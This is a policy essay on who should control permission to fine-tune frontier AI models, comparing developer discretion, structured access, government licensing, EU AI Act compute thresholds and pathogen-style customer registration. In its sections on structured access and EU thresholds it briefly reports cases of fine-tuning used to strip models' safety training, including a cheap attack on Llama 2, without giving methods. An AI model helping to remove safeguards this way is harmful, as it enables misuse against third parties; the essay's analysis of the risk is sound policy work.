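# Who should decide who may fine-tune frontier AI models: developers, regulators or standards bodies

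## Who decides today who may fine-tune a frontier model

The company that built a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually decides who may fine-tune it and under what rules. This arrangement is called developer discretion. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in its original training) and so changes how it behaves. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model to write discharge letters in its house format. Critics of developer discretion want to move some or all of this decision to governments, licensing authorities or standards bodies (organisations that write common rules for many companies).

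### What the customer does and what the developer keeps

The customer supplies the data, and the developer or a cloud company runs the training on its servers. Google Cloud, the Google division that sells the Gemini models to businesses, offers three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate hundreds or thousands of examples, each pairing an input with the answer the customer wants. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses in which the customer has marked the better one. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning needs only prompts, often a few dozen to a few hundred, and a scoring rule. The model produces several answers to each prompt, the rule scores each answer between −1 and 1, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A small firm can put together a dataset of that size, but it still needs permission to fine-tune a closed model.

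A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, so others can use it only through the developer's service or a cloud company's. Fine-tuning doesn't change this. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and then runs the tuned model at an address on Google's cloud. The customer gets a private version of Gemini but never holds a copy of it.

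Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it without asking the developer. Cloud companies also sell fine-tuning of these models as a service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, for instance, covers Meta's Llama 3.1 and lets customers retrain all of its weights. A customer whom Google turned away could still train the same model on rented hardware, so disputes about who may give permission are mostly about closed models.

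Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards that a developer has trained into a model, which is why it tends to be more restricted than ordinary use. Developers know this risk worries customers and critics. When Anthropic opened one of its small models to fine-tuning in 2024, it assured customers in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* that its technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. Anthropic was vouching for its own product, and the model was much weaker than today's.

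### The parts of an access decision

An access decision covers whether an applicant may use or fine-tune a model, and on what conditions. It has at least five parts. Google's Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations versions of Gemini for cyber defence, illustrates most of them. Fairwind's terms are about using models, but anyone who granted permission to fine-tune would have to settle the same points.

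Google decides which of its models to restrict and who is eligible to use them. It sells its ordinary Gemini 4 models to cloud customers generally but keeps the cyber versions behind an allowlist, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Its Fairwind program is intended for a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners, according to the launch statement, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google also checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations.

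A Fairwind member may open the models only to its own cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams, which limits what the models are used for. (Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.) A permission to fine-tune would also have to cover the training data, because the data shape what the model becomes. Google DeepMind requires members to track which employees have access and how they use it, and forbids them to share or resell the models.

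Developers can also revoke access. On its general Gemini service, Google can take enforcement action against a customer's entire cloud project when someone breaks the usage policies. In November 2026, Google Cloud made a label generally available that lets resellers attach an anonymous identifier to each end user's requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person and is less likely to cut off everybody else. Revoking access to a closed model, tuned or not, is technically simple because the model runs on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, but nobody can revoke access to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

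There is no logical or technical reason for one body to handle all five parts. A legislature could name the restricted models, and an independent certifier could vet applicants against a published standard. The developer could continue monitoring for misuse, while a regulator heard appeals and ordered revocations. Vetting would be easier to transfer than monitoring, because it relies on documents and interviews that an outsider can collect, while monitoring relies on logs held by whoever operates the model. A proposal that "the government should decide" who may fine-tune is incomplete until it specifies which of these parts the government would take.

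### What the companies offer now

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets organisations train their own versions of its models. Since 7 May 2026 it has accepted no fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. Since 2 July it has also turned away organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining active customers will no longer be able to start new jobs.

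Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which for most of them will be soon. In October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have little more than a week to use it, unless OpenAI's sales team agrees to provide dedicated capacity, which the company says is possible in some cases. An earlier notice in OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user counted only the GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini as open to new tuning in May. If that count was right, all of those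 models will be gone by the middle of January.

Newer models have not restored the fine-tuning access that customers are losing. In April 2026 OpenAI staff told developers that the public documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as open to fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends that customers losing a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano switch to GPT-5.4 nano, an untuned model.

The published schedule gives dates but no reasons. One participant in the forum thread guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. OpenAI decided eligibility by past fine-tuning jobs and recent use. These criteria look like a way to wind down a product and have nothing to do with how safe an applicant is. An organisation with a clean safety record but no history of fine-tuning was excluded from the first day. Existing customers could continue, and the schedule mentions no new vetting for them.

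Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own rules for who may fine-tune them there. In May 2026 it listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini as generally available for fine-tuning, with GPT-5 in private preview. Later that month it announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had reached "gated" general availability. In June, Microsoft's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* described access as "available by invitation only" and told interested customers to contact their Microsoft account team. It gives no criteria for an invitation. So in the summer of 2026, a newcomer whom OpenAI would not let fine-tune GPT-4.1 could have fine-tuned GPT-5 through Microsoft, if Microsoft had invited it.

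Google, by contrast, has been widening access. On 19 October 2026 Google Cloud made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models (3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite), and on 20 November it added Gemini 3.8 Flash, about eleven weeks after that model's general release. Earlier, in June, a developer with a real-time interview product had posted an *Allowlist request* on Google's forum, asking to tune 3.1 Flash Lite because the console offered only the older 2.5 models. That month, Google Cloud supported reinforcement learning fine-tuning only for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

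Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. Their entries in the Google Cloud release notes cover file types, output lengths and prices but don't mention tuning. This omission doesn't amount to a refusal, and Google may well open Gemini 4 to tuning later, as it did with Flash, its faster, lighter line of models.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, builds models and hosts other companies'. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed the models that customers could fine-tune on Bedrock, its AI model service: Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama models and one model from Anthropic. Amazon demonstrated reinforcement fine-tuning with its Nova 2 model and advertises the service as open to any developer at any organisation. Taken at face value, this means there is almost no eligibility test.

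The only Anthropic model on the AWS list is Claude 3 Haiku, in a version dated March 2024. As at Google, access widened in stages. In early 2024 AWS began helping customers to fine-tune Claude models through a team of its own experts, and in November of that year it opened Claude 3 Haiku to self-service. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and the model as Anthropic's most compact. By July, when Claude 3 Haiku was more than two years old, no later Claude had joined the list. Anthropic has released several generations since Claude 3 Haiku, up to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

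None of these lists includes the strongest current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Private arrangements may exist, and Microsoft's invitations show that some offers are available only through an account manager. But under the public offers, nobody outside the developer may fine-tune a frontier model in the strict sense. Customers can fine-tune only smaller or older models, so their experience is weaker evidence about the models that regulators worry about most.

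### Programmes for selected partners

Developers let chosen outsiders work with their most sensitive models. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to control access to Mythos, its cybersecurity model, and OpenAI ran a similar programme, Daybreak, for its own cyber model. Each company chose its own partners. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* covers access to the models but does not mention a right to fine-tune them, so Glasswing and Daybreak are evidence about permission to use a model, not permission to fine-tune it.

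Other cyber programmes suggest why a developer might keep the two apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google Cloud offers behind an allowlist, is a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash that Google itself trained further for security work. Anthropic achieves a similar result through its Cyber Verification Program, which reached Google's cloud in September 2026. Verified organisations may use four named Claude models for defensive work, and Anthropic lifts its default limits on dual-use requests, those that could serve an attacker as well as a defender. In both programmes, the customer gets a model better suited to security work but has no control over its training. This meets part of the demand for fine-tuning, but it does little for a bank with its own complaint categories, or for anyone whose purpose the developer has not thought of.

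Such access now seems to vary by customer. In its list of model retirements, OpenAI names a specific successor for most models, but for GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview, which closes on 1 February 2027, it recommends "The most capable cyber model available to you."

Public authorities have a limited role. Some legal duties fall on modifiers, the people and firms who change a model that someone else built. In the summer of 2026, The Next Web relayed a CNBC report that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists would need US government approval, though a White House official maintained that companies took part voluntarily. Even on CNBC's account, the approval would cover only who may use the models. Developers and their cloud partners still write and apply the rules on fine-tuning, through product lists, invitations and retirement dates that they can change on a few months' notice.

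## The case for leaving the decision with developers

Defenders of developer discretion see it as a strength that companies write the fine-tuning rules and can change them at short notice. The developer built the model and has usually tested it more than anyone else. When it hosts the fine-tuning, it can inspect the customer's training data, monitor how people use the tuned model, and switch that model off within minutes. It also risks losing customers and being sued if it makes mistakes. An official deciding on the same application would have to get most of the facts from the developer, and would then need the developer to carry out the decision.

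### Structured access and graduated release

The theory behind this position comes largely from Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). A developer who publishes a model's file loses control over how people use the model, because anyone can copy the file. Under structured access, the developer keeps the file and lets people use the model only in certain ways.

Shevlane thought that developers could not get the same result by publishing a model without some part of it. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot and get the same offensive replies.

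Shevlane divided the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, for instance, allowed keyword extraction, banned spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Modification controls stop users from altering the model to get around such rules. Anyone who holds the weights can get around the rules by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing. He proposed letting customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer would propose a change, and the developer would vet it on safety and ethical grounds. Today's fine-tuning services for closed models follow this pattern, though outsiders can't easily judge how closely developers vet each change.

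Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (such as a chat window), access through a programming interface, downloadable weights and fully open. Fine-tuning a closed model belongs at the fourth level. Each step towards openness makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control.

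A developer that keeps the weights can loosen its terms gradually and tighten them again. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while researching possible harms. Stability AI began in 2022 with a hosted version of its image model, Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked twelve days later. This argument therefore holds only for developers that can keep their weights secure.

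Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the provider of a hosted model can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access, whereas nobody can do either once the weights are public. They cite one team that removed a closed model's safety training through such a service, and another that stripped the safeguards from the largest open Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Detection is the weaker part of their argument, because a provider can revoke access only after noticing a problem.

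Structured access is a good argument for keeping the weights on a controlled server, but a developer could do that under somebody else's rules. Toh and Jain themselves would have an independent body define the tiers of access, because a developer that sorts its own models works fast but "lacks independent verification". Shevlane wrote that governments or civil society bodies could set the standards for access, and he suggested a shared hosting platform whose experts would decide access to many developers' models.

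### Knowledge and liability

Solaiman only partly supports the claim about knowledge. She thought developers were the most likely to understand a system, but that judging its effects takes a mix of expertise that one organisation rarely has. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters, the developer may know how the training changed the model but probably doesn't know what happens to patients when a letter leaves out a drug.

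*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that if developers with full access to their own models can't predict or eliminate failures, it is unclear how a government programme could certify a model as safe. This argument also weakens the case for developers, because a company that can't predict how its own model will fail can't be sure what a customer's fine-tuning will do to it.

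The defensible claim is that developers know more than officials, though less than they would like. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, offered some support for this in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026), writing that he knew nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience. Staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model. This evidence covers one administration at one moment, and a government could hire the people it lacks.

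The claim about cost is weaker. Solaiman found it unclear who should be held responsible when an AI system harms someone, and a developer that may never face a court judgment has less reason to be careful. Much of the damage would fall on third parties anyway. If a customer fine-tunes a model to write malware, the victims are the organisations it attacks, and the developer may lose little more than a customer and some reputation. Developers' superior knowledge also doesn't answer the objection, raised in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* (2026), that private companies should not decide what risks society bears.

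### The arguments against licensing

Defenders also argue that the alternative would be worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an early version of this argument about licences to build advanced models in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023). They argued that malicious actors would ignore the licence, so a government would have to watch data centres for large training runs, and this surveillance would have to become more intrusive as training got cheaper. Training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had taken 60 days to train on 384 specialised chips, which they estimated cost less than $1 million. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

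They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry. When thousands of apps run on one model, a single security flaw exposes all of them, and a model that rejects a job applicant at one company may reject her at every company that uses it. This seems to conflict with the first complaint, since a licence that nobody can enforce would not shut anyone out, but both can be true if small, law-abiding firms obey and criminals don't.

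The enforcement argument is much weaker when the licence is for fine-tuning a closed model. The government would need a handful of developers to turn away unlicensed customers, rather than having to watch data centres. Shevlane compared this to needing shops to refuse alcohol to children. People can get around both a licensing authority and a developer by using open-weight models, so this loophole isn't a reason to prefer either one.

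The concentration argument counts against leaving the decision with developers. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to build and evaluate advanced models. Letting a few companies choose who may adapt the best ones is close to what they warned against.

Since then they have become more pessimistic about restriction while accepting some mild forms of it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities is a few months at most. Holding capabilities back therefore gains little time, and they would instead work on resilience through better-defended hospitals and power grids, rewards for finding software flaws, and tighter screening of synthetic biology orders. But they say voluntary testing before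 release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, and they grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about who would hold the power to approve or block models. Its analyst Juan Londoño predicted in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that an agency with that power would punish companies that were out of political favour. He thought the danger especially high for AI because people use it to create expressive work. His main evidence was the Fable 5 order of June 2026, when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. In October, he argued in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, But What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies still had few clear limits.

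*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) described how a regulator's power over AI might grow. China began in 2022 by making internet platforms register their algorithms. Regulators later withheld approval from AI services until their models met ideological as well as safety requirements. Loesel imagined an American agency following a similar path, from asking for guardrails against cyberweapons to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

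Londoño and Loesel were both writing about the release of models. For fine-tuning, the worry about speech is stronger in some cases and almost absent in others. If a newspaper wanted to fine-tune a model on its own articles so that it writes in the paper's voice, an official deciding whether to license that would be judging the articles. A bank that tunes a model to find flaws in its own software raises no such problem. Free speech law would not rule out every licence either. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that First Amendment protection for models "does not foreclose regulation".

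Londoño considers formal pre-approval deeply flawed, but he prefers a regime set up by Congress, with published reasons and a chance to appeal, to the White House's improvised control. His complaint is not a full defence of developers, who also do badly by that standard, as Microsoft's unexplained invitations and OpenAI's unexplained closure show. The argument in the companies' favour is that an applicant refused by one of them loses one supplier, while a government can shut an applicant out of the whole market.

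### Competition between developers

If one developer unfairly turns an applicant down, another may accept them without any need for a lawyer, whereas an applicant wrongly refused by a licensing authority can only appeal. Competition may also raise standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He was discussing a bill on emergency shutdowns, and feared that companies would do only what the government required when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

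Competition protects applicants only where several developers offer fine-tuning of comparable models. Several do for smaller models, so a new applicant whom OpenAI turns away can go to Google or Amazon. But no developer publicly offers fine-tuning of the strongest closed models, so an applicant who is refused access to one cannot turn to a competitor.

Open-weight models give people more choice, and they are a respectable fallback if they really are only months behind the frontier. But access requires more than permission. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman and several colleagues argued that it also depends on resourcing, usability and utility, or roughly whether people can afford to run a system, can operate it, and can get what they need from it. A small clinic may be free to fine-tune an open model but lack the engineers to do it well, even if a cloud company supplies the hardware.

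Competition also gives a second chance to applicants whom the first developer was right to refuse. If an applicant needs approval from only one of four companies, the least careful company sets the effective standard. Competition protects applicants from unfair refusals better than it protects the public from reckless approvals, and anyone who relies on it to defend developer control has to accept some reckless approvals.

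Developers may also withdraw fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning may reflect scarce computing power, weak demand or worry about misuse, and outsiders can't tell which. Shevlane noted that OpenAI had earlier kept GPT-3 behind an interface partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse. Customers whose products depend on a tuned model lose the model whatever the reason. But the reason matters to everyone else, because a refusal on safety grounds, unlike a business decision, should make other developers wary of the same applicant or the same kind of tuning.

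### What defenders concede

Few opponents of licensing ask the public to simply trust developers. Sixteen days after the licensing post, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, carried a post calling on generative AI companies to publish transparency reports. In their 2026 essay, they listed transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research as common ground between people who disagree about how abnormal AI is. Loesel favours CAISI's voluntary tests before release. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), Londoño wrote that he would accept a federal statute if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. After the November elections, he urged the new Congress to pass light-touch rules that address core concerns, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

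*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller version of this middle position under the motto "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models and outsiders would test the claims. The law would protect whistleblowers, and a reporting system would collect evidence of harm after release.

Some developers have called for more government control than the people who defend their discretion. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. Transformer reports that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Both proposals are about building or releasing models, and neither would take the choice of who may fine-tune them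 away from developers.

Kapoor and Narayanan stop short of supporting licensing because they expect it to lead to further restrictions. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and then hosted access, so they ask anyone who proposes such controls to say in advance where the controls would end. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) also warns that requiring approval would politicize development, since each decision would affect a company's next product. Officials would have much less to withhold from companies if the law required only disclosure.

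Some who would leave the decision with developers are wary even of required disclosure. In comments on one bill, the Cato Institute warned that voluntary standards, required disclosures and outside auditors could together push developers to narrow the range of lawful speech. It wanted the standards to be content-neutral.

These concessions do little for applicants. The disclosures that Bommasani and colleagues propose cover matters such as data acquisition, security practices, testing and downstream effects, so a customer refused by a developer would still get no explanation and no hearing. Requiring developers to publish their access criteria and explain refusals would help while leaving the decision with them, and defenders of developer control who already accept transparency have little reason to object. But a company could still claim that it refused for safety reasons when its reasons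 were commercial, and only someone with access to its records could check.

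## The case for a government licence

A public authority could demand those records and overrule the company. Supporters of licensing want the authority to decide before anyone takes the risk. They may mean a release licence, which allows a developer to release a model, or a customer licence, which allows a particular person or organisation to use or fine-tune a restricted model. American law has both kinds for strong painkillers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug for sale, and the Drug Enforcement Administration registers the doctors and pharmacies that may handle it.

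Most proposals for licensing AI cover the release of models, which is easier to license than fine-tuning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A licence for customers who fine-tune models could involve everyone those companies sell to. Supporters of such a licence have to borrow arguments about release, some of which fit fine-tuning better than others.

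### How approval before release would work

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of this case in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which later proposals often cite. They started from three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer neither expected nor noticed. Once it is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. And its abilities can spread quickly beyond the developer's control, for example when someone steals or publishes the weights. They concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

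Their remedies range from mild to strict. Companies could voluntarily certify that they meet a common standard. A supervisory authority could publicly name and fine companies that broke it. Under a licence, a developer would have to show that it met the standard before deploying a model widely, and perhaps before training one. They considered licensing training because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because companies often use new models internally first.

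Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest AI, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. The case is stronger now that developers restrict their cyber models to customers on allowlists, which suggests that they consider some models too dangerous to sell to everybody. But it still applies to only a handful of models, and wouldn't justify requiring a licence from a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters in its house format.

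Fine-tuning affects which models would need a licence. Under one definition, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if someone could fine-tune it to pose a severe risk to public safety, even in one narrow field. A licensing authority would therefore have to test what a model could do after customers fine-tune it, as well as what it does at release.

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a procedure based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs. A developer would need authorisation before starting a very large training run. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer could legally deploy it. The card could include a rule on who may fine-tune the model,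 which the developer would have to enforce.

Salvador's main evidence that this works was that American commercial aviation had two deaths between 2010 and the time of writing, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 has since killed 67 people. Aircraft engineers had decades to learn which tests predict a crash. Salvador listed the lack of reliable experiments for AI and the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements among the five main obstacles to the scheme. A customer licence would face a similar problem, since there is little evidence yet on which applicants go on to misuse a tuned model.

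### Why a public authority might choose better

Drug licensing in the United States grew out of a case in which a company risked other people's lives. In 1937, as Salvador recounts, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had tested the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

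Salvador sees the same imbalance in AI, where a few companies collect the rewards and the public carries much of the risk. Fine-tuning fits this description well, because the developer collects the fee while outsiders would bear most of the damage done by a reckless customer. Courts could correct some of the imbalance by making the developer or the customer pay for the damage. But *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that victims would struggle to prove carelessness when the companies hold most of the information, and that a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

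A licence would also stop applicants from shopping around. Suppose four developers sell fine-tuning of comparable models, and each wrongly accepts a dangerous applicant 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous applicant who tries all four has a 34% chance of being accepted by at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). A licensing office with the same error rate would approve 10% of dangerous applicants. If the developers kept their own checks on licence holders, the chance would fall to about 3%.

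By the same arithmetic, a single licensing office would turn away more honest applicants. If the office and each of four developers wrongly refuse 10% of them, the office turns away one in ten, while only one in 10,000 is refused by all four developers. Real companies look at similar evidence and make similar mistakes, so the differences in wrong acceptances and wrong refusals would both be smaller in practice. Which error matters more depends on the model. Wrongly refusing a hospital does more harm than it prevents if the model can only write letters. If the model can find exploitable flaws in banking software, one wrong acceptance could do more harm than many wrong refusals.

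The best argument for public involvement is that governments can search records that developers can't. A developer can check an applicant's address, ownership and public court history, but not police fingerprint files or intelligence reports. A hostile government that wanted to fine-tune a cyber model would probably apply through a firm with a clean public record. Another government's security services might know who was behind that firm, but the developer almost certainly wouldn't.

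This argument supports a government check more than a government decision. Before selling a rifle, a licensed American gun dealer normally has the FBI or a state agency check the buyer, and gets back an approval, a refusal or a delay. The dealer never sees the buyer's file and may decline the sale even after an approval. A developer could similarly ask the government to check someone who wants to fine-tune a model, and make the rest of the decision itself.

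### What the law already asks of modifiers

The European Union has rules for people who modify other companies' models, but it does not require them to hold a licence. Under its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that, under Recital 97 of the Act, a general-purpose model can be fine-tuned into a new model. The recital left open how much fine-tuning turns a customer into a provider.

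The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) set the threshold for modifications at one third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that those who modify a model become providers only above this threshold, and that most fine-tuning will fall below it. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the threshold is an indicator of the underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

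A modifier who crosses the line usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. The duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that, under the guidelines, someone who crosses the line with one of these models takes on all the duties of that class, including notifying the Commission. The original developer can fine-tune its own model as much as it likes without creating a new one, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

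The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

A short calculation shows how high the line is. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts just the active ones.

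A customer who fine-tunes a model with 10¹² active parameters on 10¹⁰ tokens of data, or several billion words, uses about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²² operations. If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, this is 0.6% of it. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the customer would need about 56 times as much data to reach it. A hospital that fine-tunes the model with one pass through 5,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0003% of the original training.

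Customers of closed models often don't know how much computing the developer used. In that case, the guidelines use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The hospital would use far less computing than either threshold.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger. The $200 attack on Llama 2's safeguards showed that a modifier can make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the European computing threshold. The rule that spares the hospital a lot of paperwork also exempts people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards.

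Compute is easier to defend as a measure when regulators want to know how capable the whole model is. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning before deployment probably counts towards the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because the threshold covers all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but did not specify how to treat fine-tuning.

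*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to look at the kind of change instead. They would treat minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavier fine-tuning, training on human feedback and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. The Act already uses a similar test for high-risk AI systems, since anyone who substantially modifies one becomes its provider regardless of the computing used.

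China has a form of release licence that also applies to some companies that modify existing models. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 services that had completed the filing and another 105 applications that had used a simpler local registration because they ran on a model somebody else had already filed. The rules cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to a company that fine-tunes a model only for its own staff.

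In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Even if enforced, the rule would have done little about hosted fine-tuning, because no weights are exported when a customer in another country tunes a closed model on the developer's American servers.

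### Registering the people who fine-tune

None of these rules requires a customer to get permission before fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues propose something closer to a customer licence. If the original model is regulated, their proposal would place duties on anyone who knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has another reason to think the change has created an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register with a public authority, describe the changes and the intended use, and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new safeguards had dealt with it.

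They also suggest treating heavy computing use as a possible warning sign, perhaps starting at 10% of the threshold for regulating the original model. Under the European threshold, that would be 10²⁴ operations, about 17 times what the customer with 10¹⁰ tokens would use. Their test of whether someone has weakened the safeguards would therefore catch more of the dangerous cases than the computing figure. But the test is weakened by the fact that people who remove safeguards on purpose are unlikely to register.

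For closed models, the government could make the developer responsible for policing fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues describe rules under which a developer would have to vet customers before letting them modify a model, watch for tuning on material about chemical or biological weapons, and cut off anyone who tried it. A developer might also have to refuse customers who had broken the rules with another company's model. That would require a central register, which would prevent much of the problem of applicants trying one developer after another, without a public office having to approve each applicant.

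They expect duties on developers to be necessary and would add duties on modifiers only if harm persisted. Their reluctance is mostly practical. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations in many countries, and compliance costs burden a start-up more than a big company. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it. But rules that apply only to developers leave the regulator unable to act directly against a reckless customer, and could encourage developers to forbid fine-tuning.

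### A customer licence for dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program shows what a full customer licence involves. Anderljung and colleagues cite it as a case where the government controls research as well as sales. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme, which covers several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. For much of the past decade, between 200 and 300 organisations have been registered.

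A laboratory must register before it acquires any of these agents. It must name the agents, the rooms, the planned work and an official responsible for compliance, and it needs plans for security, safety and emergencies. A registration lasts at most three years and covers only the work it describes, so the laboratory must apply to amend it before adding a pathogen or starting a riskier kind of experiment.

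Everyone who will have access to the agents also needs personal clearance. They send fingerprints and a form to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Federal law bars several groups, including fugitives, citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, and people convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Clearance lasts at most three years.

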